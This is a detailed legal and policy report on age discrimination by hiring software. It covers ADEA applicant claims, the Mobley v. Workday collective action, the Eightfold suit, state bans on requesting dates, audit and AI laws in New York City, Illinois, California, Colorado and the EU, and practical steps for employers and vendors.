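The dispute is over section 4(a)(2) of the ADEA, under which an employer may not, because of age, "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that would deprive "any individual" of job opportunities "or otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee". The two appeals courts relied on the word "otherwise". They reasoned that if losing an opportunity is one way of harming a person's "status as an employee", the person must already be an employee. The preceding paragraph of the statute, which covers intentional discrimination, does mention refusing to hire. The courts also noted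 that Congress added "applicants for employment" to the matching sentence in Title VII in 1972 but did not change the ADEA.

A federal trial court in San Francisco reached the opposite conclusion in Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2017), a case about an accounting firm that filled its junior posts largely by recruiting on campuses. AARP (2026), whose legal foundation helped represent the plaintiffs in both Rabin and Kleber, sets out the reasoning in a brief. Congress wrote "any individual" rather than "employee", which it used elsewhere in the Act, and the narrow reading makes the phrase redundant. The Supreme Court's leading disparate-impact case, Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), interpreted the same words in Title VII before the 1972 change, and the judge in Rabin thought Griggs covered applicants as well. In a later Title VII case, the Supreme Court also accepted that "employee" can sometimes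 mean a prospective employee. PricewaterhouseCoopers settled in 2020 for about $11.6 million.

The two appeals courts probably have the better argument on grammar alone. But their reading oddly lets a 58-year-old employee who wants a promotion challenge a limit on experience, while denying that challenge to a 58-year-old outsider who wants the same job. It also matters a great deal for hiring software, whose effects are often unintended. The Illinois man whose complaint about a 1980 date limit began the 2017 investigation lives in the Seventh Circuit, where an applicant blocked by a carelessly designed menu now has no federal disparate-impact claim. Such an applicant would have to prove intent or rely on state law.

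### What the federal government stopped doing

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC had already removed its guidance on hiring software from its website on 27 January, though that document covered Title VII, not the ADEA. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact.

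A former Amazon delivery driver, Leah Cross, lost her investigation this way and sued the EEOC. A federal judge in Washington dismissed her case in November 2025, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The judge held that courts cannot make an agency investigate more, and noted that Cross could sue Amazon herself.

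Private suits remain available because an executive order can direct agencies but cannot repeal a statute or overrule *Smith v. City of Jackson*. But applicants have lost help from the EEOC. The agency can demand an employer's records at no cost to the person who complained, which matters most when she has only a rejection e-mail and the employer holds the figures. Without an investigation, she must find a lawyer willing to start a case before seeing any data. The loss of the agency's own lawsuits matters less. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had brought none over an employer's use of AI even before the order (its case against iTutorGroup concerned a written age rule). But it had supported private plaintiffs. The EEOC backed Derek Mobley when he defeated most of Workday's motion to dismiss his case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias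 Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any employer. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Since 2017, he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. His résumé listed a 1995 finance degree, so anyone who read it could estimate his age.

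Mobley (2025), in *Motion for Conditional Certification of Collective Action*, describes an application he sent at 12:55 one morning in January 2022, which was rejected at 1:50. Jill Hughes, a medical writer of the same age with 28 years' experience, received rejections at 2:40 on a Sunday morning and at 11 on a weekday night. In some of them she was told that she did not meet the minimum requirements, although she says she met all of them. The timing suggests that no person read these applications, but it does not show why the software rejected them, since a yes-or-no question about a licence can also trigger a rejection at any hour.

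The complaint alleges that Workday's tools are trained on biased data. It says they learn from an employer's current staff and draw on pymetrics, the games-based assessment described earlier, so an employer with a young workforce is recommended more young people. Workday denies this. It told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" traits such as age. Even if that is true, it does not answer a disparate-impact claim, because a model can reject most older applicants without being given anyone's age, as the one in the earlier worked example did.

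### When the vendor is liable

The ADEA regulates employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley try again. In July 2024, Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of the employers that used it. The ADEA's definition of "employer" includes an employer's agents, and Lin reasoned that companies cannot escape the law by handing a traditional task such as hiring to someone else. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

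Her test was whether the software takes part in the decision. She accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. But if an employer sorts applicants by age in Excel and refuses to interview those above a certain row, the maker of the spreadsheet has not helped to choose anyone. Whether software meets this test therefore depends on how it excludes older applicants.

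| What shut her out | Claim against the employer | Claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A menu that omits her graduation year | Disparate impact, where courts let applicants bring it | Doubtful, since a menu recommends nobody |
| A graduation-year filter that a recruiter set | Disparate treatment if the year stood in for age; otherwise disparate impact | Probably none |
| A rule with an age limit that the employer wrote | Disparate treatment | Probably none |
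| A vendor's model that scores older people lower | Disparate impact | Disparate impact, as the employer's agent |

The vendor is thus most exposed in the last case, where an applicant has least chance of seeing what happened.

Agency law poses a problem for Mobley because an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, and an employer cannot inspect Workday's model or watch it run. Workday could argue that this makes it an independent contractor. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the employer needs only a right to control the work, which it has because it can switch features off, override a result or end the contract, even if it seldom does. Chang writes mainly about Title VII, but the ADEA has parallel wording on agents. The argument does not rely on the EEOC's withdrawn guidance.

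Workday's defence that customers control its tools makes it look more like an agent working under their direction, but also more like the supplier of a simple tool such as a spreadsheet. Lin has ruled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would make Workday an agent, and no appeals court has reviewed that ruling.

Lin also had to decide whether 100 rejections made bias plausible, and she thought their number and timing did. Figures that the plaintiffs later took from a Workday witness allow a rough check. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's 100 applications had that chance of success, the probability of 100 rejections would be about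 1 in 2,700. But many online vacancies attract far more than 13 applicants per offer. With a 2% chance each time, about one applicant in eight would get no offers from 100 applications. The rejections justify examining Workday's data, which is all Lin used them for, but cannot replace it.

### Who is in the collective

Under the ADEA, people can sue together in a collective action, which each of them must choose to join. Courts in California usually decide in two steps whether the members are similar enough. First, the court considers only whether the allegations make this plausible, and if they do, it sends notices to potential members. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, the court applies a much stricter test.

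Mobley passed the first step on 16 May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and that result must have gone to the employer or caused an automatic rejection. The collective excludes anyone the software screened only by criteria the employer had picked, because in that case Workday is only applying the employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet would.

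Workday objected that it recommends nobody. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant rated "low" could count as someone Workday had not recommended. She left the two sides to work out whether an applicant rated "good" could too.

Workday also objected that many members would have been unqualified for the jobs they wanted. Lin answered that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, and that an unqualified applicant can claim this injury too, at least when asking the court to stop the practice. Qualifications would matter later, when the court considered monetary relief.

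Workday also objected to the size of the case. It estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and warned of hundreds of millions of possible plaintiffs. "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," Lin wrote. She suggested using graduation year or length of experience to identify people over 40 in records without ages, as a court had done in an earlier case against Google. Recruiters might use the same information to exclude older applicants.

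In July 2025 Lin added applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. On 2 December she approved a plan for notifying people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining. More than 15,000 people joined, which is a large number for a lawsuit but a tiny share of what Workday had predicted, as one would expect when members have to opt in.

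### The rulings of 2026

At a hearing in January, Judge Lin said the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Meanwhile, Workday asked her to dismiss the age claim, arguing that applicants cannot claim disparate impact under the ADEA, as the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had held.

Workday's newer argument relied on Loper Bright (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable. Workday said that Rabin had depended on deference to the EEOC and so had lost its basis. It also argued that Congress's failed attempts to amend the ADEA to cover applicants implied that the Act did not already cover them. On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected both arguments. She held that Rabin had not depended on deference and that courts may still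 give weight to an agency's view when they find it persuasive, as she did the EEOC's long-standing view. She rejected the argument about failed amendments because the Supreme Court had turned down similar ones before.

Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, called Workday's arguments sketchy and guessed that the company was playing for time until it could settle. That is too dismissive of Workday's main argument, since two full appeals courts agree with it. The EEOC's support could also weaken. Courts give more weight to an agency's view if the agency has held it consistently, so Lin would have less to rely on if the present EEOC formally changed its position.

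Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. Lin refused in early July because an early appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The Ninth Circuit will therefore probably not consider the question until after a final judgment, if the case gets that far. Until then, the collective includes people in Chicago and Atlanta who could not bring the same claim in their local federal courts.

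Lin's ruling of 22 June may matter as much. She allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act by people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues explain that under this law, a company that carries out hiring tasks for an employer is directly liable for its own actions. If the ruling stands, a Florida applicant who has no federal disparate-impact claim may have one under California law, provided the vendor is based in California. Lin also let Hughes argue that the software picks up signs of illness, such as medical leave. She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants with these tools.

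The plaintiffs asked on 14 September for permission to make the case a class action as well, with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. People are included in an ordinary class action unless they opt out, so the age claims could cover far more people than the 15,000. Those claims presumably rest on California law, since the ADEA requires each member to opt in.

### Workday's attempt to break up the collective

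On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to dissolve the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings from the court papers. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and makes three main points.

One difficulty is that the plaintiffs are challenging several features, which employers use in different ways. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday, and each decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Candidate Skills Match compares résumés with job postings, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for new vacancies. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data. In 2025 Judge Lin was willing to treat them all as one policy, because a nationwide practice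 can have a discriminatory effect overall even if some branches show none. That reasoning fits one model used by many employers better than it fits three separately developed products. She could keep a smaller collective for each feature, but the plaintiffs would then need separate evidence for each.

Workday also says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. This is a serious problem under Lin's definition. The plaintiffs' sworn statements describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, so fewer than one in five of these employers could have used the AI on them. The applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups.

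The comparison is less damaging than it sounds. People join a lawsuit like this because employers have rejected them, so their statements were bound to be full of rejections. A useful comparison would compare how often older and younger applicants were selected at employers that used the features and at employers that did not. The members also could not have known which employers used the features, since a rejection e-mail does not mention Candidate Skills Match, but Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have turned on its AI features. Still, someone who applied only to employers that left the features off has no claim against Workday, even if those employers treated them unfairly.

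The third point may be the most important. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. A disparate-impact case needs a measured gap between older and younger applicants, and after more than three years the age claim apparently has none.

The plaintiffs tried to get the data, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence, refused to make Workday hand over its own tests for bias. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant records, which it stores but does not legally control. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for these records. The judge did order Workday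 to produce government reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

According to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Workday said publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". The magistrate judge held that Workday did not waive privilege over the tests merely by mentioning them outside court. If Workday wanted to rely on the results at trial, it would probably have to disclose them. The ruling gives other vendors a reason to have lawyers run their tests, which keeps bad results out of court but also prevents the public from seeing good ones.

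The missing ages do not necessarily defeat the claim. If the records include graduation years, an expert could estimate ages from them, as Lin suggested in 2025, and correct for errors by asking a sample of the 15,000 members for their birth dates. It is unclear whether the plaintiffs have graduation years for enough applicants, including the younger ones needed for comparison.

The plaintiffs argue in their 2025 motion that they should stay together because every application on Workday's platform went through the same screening process. They say one set of statistics can therefore answer the question of disparate impact for everyone, and that the same is true of Workday's defence that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Mobley adds that Workday handled nearly 22% of American job openings in May 2023, which makes it hard for a job seeker to avoid. Workday's figures on 112 and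 500 employers most directly challenge the claim about a shared process.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that if she dissolves the collective, she would dismiss the members' claims, but they could still sue separately. Few would, because an expert analysis of Workday's software would cost far more than one person's lost pay. If she keeps the collective, the plaintiffs must still prove the gap, and Workday could then argue that matching skills to a job is a reasonable factor other than age. That defence would be strong if the software really measures skills, but weaker if a "low" score often came from an older job title or a gap in the dates.

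### Eightfold and the law on consumer reports

In January 2026, another group of job seekers sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI in California without alleging age discrimination. They allege that Eightfold built reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, using personal information from unverified outside sources, and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success". Mills describes the case, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, as one under consumer-reporting law.

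The main federal law of that kind is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers background checks for jobs as well as credit reports. Before an employer obtains such a report, it must tell the applicant in writing and get her permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy. The company that compiled it must let her see her file and correct mistakes. If the company breaks these rules wilfully, she can recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving that she lost anything.

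For such a claim, the office manager would have to show that Eightfold's ranking was a consumer report and that nobody told her about it. She would not need anyone's age data or proof that the software treated older people worse. The allegation about outside sources matters because the Act is aimed at companies that gather information about people and supply it to others. A vendor that only compares her résumé with the employer's job description has a better argument that the Act does not cover it.

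If she won, she might learn that her file left out the bookkeeping course she took in 2019, and could have it corrected. But the Act does not forbid a low score based on an accurately reported 1990 degree. A vendor could send her the report, get her permission and still rank her below younger applicants. She would then have a copy of her score, but would have to challenge the ranking under the ADEA.

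## Rules on collecting dates and testing hiring software

An applicant can sue only after an employer has rejected her. Lawmakers have tried to step in earlier, by stopping employers from asking for dates that reveal age and by regulating the software used to evaluate applicants.

### State bans on asking for dates

Four American states have passed laws specifically against age questions on job applications. Connecticut's *An Act Deterring Age Discrimination in Employment Applications* (2021), the first of these, makes it a discriminatory practice to request or require age, date of birth, or dates of school attendance or graduation "on an initial employment application". An employer may still ask if age is a genuine qualification for the job or if another law requires the information. Delaware adopted nearly the same wording a year later, and Colorado and Oregon then passed stricter versions.

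| State | In force since | How long the ban lasts | What an applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 1 October 2021 | The initial application | File a discrimination complaint, then sue |
| Delaware | September 2022 | The initial application | File a discrimination complaint, then sue |
| Colorado | 1 July 2024 | The initial application, in all its parts | Complain to the labour department, but not sue |
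| Oregon | 26 September 2025 | Until the end of the first interview, or until a conditional offer if there is no interview | Complain to the labour bureau or sue |

Some small firms are exempt from these rules. Delaware's law applies to employers with at least four employees, according to ADP's *Delaware prohibits employers from seeking age-related info* (2022). Connecticut's minimum was three when the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research reported it in 2021, but the state has since lowered it to one. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3187* (2025) also covers employment agencies.

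The exceptions are narrow. A restaurant must know that a server is old enough to handle alcohol, but it doesn't need her birth date. According to the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #9B* (2024), it may ask whether she will be at least 18 when she starts, and may look at her driving licence only after offering her the job. Under the Delaware Code's *Unlawful employment practices; employer practices* (2024), an employer that relies on age as a qualification must establish that age is "an essential component" of the ability to do the job, so wanting a young team would not qualify.

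Colorado's rules also cover résumés and transcripts, which an employer may request only if it tells applicants that they may black out their dates. An employer cannot avoid the rules by asking for a birth date on a second form days later, because the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics treats both forms as part of the initial application. The division's example of an unlawful form is the one Texas uses for state jobs.

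Colorado's penalties are mild. The Colorado General Assembly's *Job Application Fairness Act* (2023) punishes a first violation with a warning and an order to comply within 15 business days. An employer that ignores the order or breaks the law again faces a fine of up to $1,000, and up to $2,500 for violations after that. Each job posting counts as one violation however many people respond, so a first-time violator that asks 10,000 applicants for their birth dates on a single posting gets a warning rather than a fine. The warning is not evidence of discrimination under the state's general anti-discrimination law.

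None of the four statutes mentions employment dates. An employer in any of these states cannot ask the 58-year-old office manager when she finished her degree, but it can apparently ask when she started her first job, even though the answer to both is 1990. The Colorado agency extends the ban to questions whose answers would similarly reveal age, such as which election an applicant first voted in, but does not list first jobs. The laws also restrict only what employers ask, so a recruiter who finds a graduation year on a LinkedIn profile can still filter by it without breaking them.

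AARP lists California, Minnesota and Pennsylvania as states whose discrimination laws also ban age questions during hiring. California's regulations go further than any of the four statutes. Since July 2020 they have prohibited online forms whose menus have age-based cut-off dates, the feature the 70-year-old in Illinois complained about.

New York may follow with *New York Senate Bill S02271* (2025), which would extend the ban to interviews. The Senate passed it in June 2025 and again in March 2026, but *Employment Updates from the End of New York’s 2026 Legislative Session* (Cronin, Small and Whitman, 2026) does not list it among the bills that passed both houses.

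### The federal bill

The main federal bill on older applicants, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Older Job Applicants Act of 2025* (2025), would insert "or applicants for employment" after "employees" in section 4(a)(2) of the ADEA. Two appeals courts relied on the current wording to rule that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims. The bill would also require the EEOC to count the age claims that job applicants have brought since 2015, but it would not ban questions about dates.

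Under that wording, a 58-year-old in Chicago could challenge a cap on experience without proving why the employer set it. The employer could still argue that the cap was a reasonable factor other than age.

The bill has sponsors from both parties, but it is unlikely to pass soon. The House passed an earlier version 224 to 200 in November 2021, according to AARP's *House Votes to Protect Older Job Applicants From Discrimination*, but the Senate did not take it up. The present bill went to a House committee on 19 September 2025, and Congress Docket's *POJA Act of 2025* listed no later action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027. If it passed, applicants would have to bring most of these cases themselves, because the EEOC no longer investigates disparate impact.

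### Whether hiding dates helps

The most certain benefit of a date ban is that applicants no longer have to give dates to complete an application. Andrea Meyer of AARP's Oregon office described online forms that do not let people continue without entering a graduation date.

It is harder to tell whether a ban gets older applicants more jobs, because employers eventually learn their age. Neumark, one of the economists behind the American correspondence study, has also analysed hiring records from a restaurant chain accused of age discrimination, comparing stages at which managers could and could not see applicants' ages. Older applicants did about as well as younger ones while their age was hidden, but fell behind once managers met them. This suggests that a ban would move some of the discrimination from the application form to the interview. A ban would still have some value, because applicants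 who get an interview can argue their case.

Employers may also guess at information they cannot ask for. The best-known example comes from "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more calls than matching Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer see who had a record apparently assumed that more of the Black applicants did.

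The parallel with age is imperfect. Without the question about a criminal record, employers had little besides race to help them guess who had one. An employer guessing an applicant's age has better clues, such as 36 years of experience, so hiding the graduation year may change less. The people most at risk from bad guesses are probably those in their early forties, whom an employer might take for 55.

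A French experiment suggests another drawback of hiding applicants' personal details. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied a public employment service that removed names, ages and other personal details from résumés before sending them to firms that had agreed to take part. Applicants from immigrant backgrounds did worse than when firms saw full résumés, probably because these firms had been making allowances for them. Similarly, an employer willing to overlook a 58-year-old's old software certificate might not do so without knowing the applicant's age.

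Colorado's notice about blacking out dates could still let employers infer age, because older applicants may be more likely to remove their dates. Suppose 50 younger and 50 older people apply, and 5 of the younger and 30 of the older ones remove their dates. Of the 35 résumés without dates, 30 (86%) come from older applicants, so an employer that set those résumés aside would exclude mostly older people. Software could prevent this by removing the dates from everyone's résumé before a recruiter sees it.

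Date bans also make it harder to test hiring software for age bias. The four laws forbid employers even to request the information, so an application form can't include a voluntary question for a bias audit. In Connecticut, Delaware and Colorado, an employer can probably ask in a survey sent after its decision. In Oregon, the ban lasts until an interview or an offer. An applicant rejected by software gets neither, so on a literal reading the employer can never ask her. Legislators could solve this with an exception for voluntary answers that recruiters never see.

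### New York City's audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have hiring software tested, but not for age. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, the results are public and candidates have been notified. The final rule of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires auditors to calculate selection rates for the categories of race and sex that large employers already report to the EEOC. That federal report does not include age, which is probably why the audits don't either. Colorado will collect the same report from larger employers from July 2027, according to Employment Law Worldview, so its figures will also omit age.

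Many employers can conclude that the law does not apply to them. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, the law covers a tool only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision. A company that gives a human manager that role needs no audit, and nobody checks in advance whether the company is right to consider itself exempt. In *Null Compliance*, investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick et al. (2025) found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An outsider cannot tell whether the others broke the law, used no such tool or relied on the exemption.

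In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years.

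The two complaints don't show that applicants were content, because, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), applicants often don't know when AI has screened them. The city had the most trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, so an employer that ignored the law completely was less likely to get caught than one that published a flawed audit.

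The law also does not require employers to act on bad results, according to Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023). An employer must publish a poor impact ratio but can keep using the tool, though the figures may help someone bring a discrimination claim. Penalties for breaking the law itself are up to $1,500 per violation per day. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

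### State laws that cover age

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and ban them from using it to discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as motives, and the Act protects people aged 40 or over, so an older applicant in Illinois may have a state claim where the federal one fails. The ban applies to recruitment and hiring, but it forbids AI that subjects "employees" to discrimination. The Seventh Circuit rejected Dale Kleber's claim because it read the same word in federal law as excluding job applicants. Courts will probably read the Illinois ban as covering applicants, since its reference to hiring would otherwise make little sense. The Act forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics but does not mention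 graduation years.

California's regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law, which covers age, to almost any computer process that helps to make an employment decision. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and graduation year fits that definition well. Employers must keep the data for four years. The regulations don't require bias testing, but a court may consider whether an employer tested, how recently, and what it did about the results. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described growing pressure on employers, though its title suggests that race has attracted more attention than age.

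Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious of these laws. It would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including by age, and employers to assess their systems every year. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires notice of automated decisions, explanations of unfavourable ones and a way for people to correct their data. Under it, the office manager could correct a wrong graduation year, but not a low score based on the correct year.

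Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which began to take effect in October 2026, bars employers from blaming automated software as a defense against a discrimination complaint. Its requirement to tell applicants about such software takes effect a year later.

| Rule | Start | Does it cover age? | Does anyone have to test for bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | No | Yes, every year |
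| California regulations | October 2025 | Yes | No, but tests can help an employer in court |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | January 2026 | Yes | No |
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | October 2026 | Yes, through the state's discrimination law | No |
| Colorado's replacement law | January 2027 | Only indirectly | No |
| EU AI Act, hiring duties | December 2027 | Yes | Yes, vendors must check their data |

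Some of the American rules in the table require tests but leave age out of them, and the rest cover age but don't require tests. Illinois also defines AI narrowly, as a system that infers its outputs from the information it receives. That excludes a menu of years that starts in 1980 and a rule written by a person, like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used. An applicant blocked by either one has to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

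### The European Union

The EU's Directive 2000/78, adopted in 2000, banned age discrimination at work long before the EU regulated AI. It expressly covers selection criteria and recruitment conditions, so European applicants avoid the American argument about who counts as an employee. It protects people of any age, including a 25-year-old whom an employer considers too young. An employer may treat age groups differently if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The directive's examples include a maximum recruitment age for a job that needs long training.

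European applicants have the same trouble getting evidence as American ones. In the Meister case (2012), an engineer in Germany suspected discrimination by age, sex and ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything at all can count against it.

The AI Act should help a little with this. It classes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Vendors must check their data, as described earlier, and employers must tell candidates that they use such a system, have a competent person oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

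### Cost, federal pre-emption and who should test

Employers object to these laws mostly because of cost. A company that hires in Denver, Chicago and New York has to follow different rules on notices, records and audits in each city, and a small firm may need the same legal advice as a large one. Testing a model with invented résumés is cheap, but it is expensive to find out real applicants' ages and pay someone independent to analyse the results.

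The technology industry and the Trump administration want one federal rule to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on those laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination because it might force models to produce false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Even an act of Congress that overrode state AI laws would probably leave the bans on asking for dates in place, because they apply to an employer's questions regardless of its software.

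The complaint about false results has some merit. The Austrian employment service's low scores for older job seekers may have been accurate forecasts, and if so, equalising them would have made them less accurate. But the model in the earlier worked example badly underrated older people without a certificate, so testing it by age and correcting it would have made it more accurate.

Vendors and employers also disagree about who should do the testing. A vendor understands its model and can pool data from many customers, but the test result depends on how each customer uses the model. With the average age gap that Bone and colleagues measured, the impact ratio is 0.89 when half of all candidates pass but about 0.60 when only the top 2% do. Only the first ratio meets the four-fifths rule, so a vendor cannot certify the model without knowing what cut-off the employer will use.

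An employer that tests only its own results may hire too few people to detect an age disparity. It makes sense for the vendor to test the model at several cut-offs before selling it, and for the employer to check the results for its own applicants. Neither has much incentive to test thoroughly, because a bad result is evidence against the company that holds it. New York's requirement for an independent auditor and public results is therefore worth copying, with age added to the categories tested.

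### What an employer can do

An employer can start by removing questions about birth dates, graduation years and the start of a first job, which it doesn't need to decide whom to interview. If the job has a legal minimum age, the form can ask a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant meets it. The form can ask for the last ten or fifteen years of work history and make earlier jobs optional. A company with one national form can satisfy all four state bans by following Oregon's rule on timing and adding Colorado's notice about résumés. Fisher Phillips also advises employers to check the recruiters and websites that collect applications for them, because a job site may still ask for dates that the employer has removed from its own form.

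Employers should turn off search filters for graduation year, except when looking for current students, and avoid setting maximum years of experience. A manager who thinks a job needs a maximum should have to write down why before the search begins. This takes a few minutes and gives the employer a recorded reason if a court later asks for one.

Good records protect both the employer and the applicant. They should show who searched, which filters they used, the score and cut-off for each application, the software version, and the question at which applicants gave up. California's four-year retention period is reasonable for all these records.

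An employer can avoid a dispute like Workday's over who controls applicants' records if its contract with the vendor includes a right to export them in full. The employer should also ask for test results by age band, with people over 50 and over 60 shown separately, and for notice when the vendor changes the model. It should not accept a promise that the software "does not use age" in place of these terms.

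Someone should then test the system. A 65-year-old who fills in the form with real dates will need only a few minutes to find any limit on the earliest year it accepts. For software that scores applicants, the employer can use the paired applications and random interviews described earlier.

### What a vendor can do

A vendor can remove earliest-year limits from every customer's form at once. A text box that accepts any plausible year is simplest. If the form needs a menu, the list should always start at the same early year. In 2026, a list starting in 1940 would shut out only people over 101, even if the earliest date they enter is from age 15. The software that reads résumés should accept the same range of years. An error message should name the field that caused it and offer another way to continue.

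Test data should include enough older people to reveal a problem, and the vendor should report results separately for people in their forties, fifties and sixties. The vendor should test with both full work histories and short profiles, and at both strict and loose cut-offs. It should also say how many older people were in the data, so that a customer with many older applicants can judge whether the results apply to those applicants.

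Some settings are better left out of hiring software. Employers need to reject applicants by birth date only to enforce a legal minimum or maximum age, so the software can block any other rejection rule based on birth date. It can also limit the use of graduation year to finding current students, and offer an experience slider that sets a minimum but no maximum.

Customers will ask for some of these settings back, and a vendor afraid of losing customers may prefer a warning to removing the settings. Handshake could extend its existing warning about degree types to graduation dates. The recruiter who searched for graduates from 2012 onwards could then see that the filter would remove 160 of 300 candidates, about 100 of them probably over 40. The vendor could also log that the recruiter saw the warning, which would discourage recruiters from ignoring it because they might have to explain why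 later.
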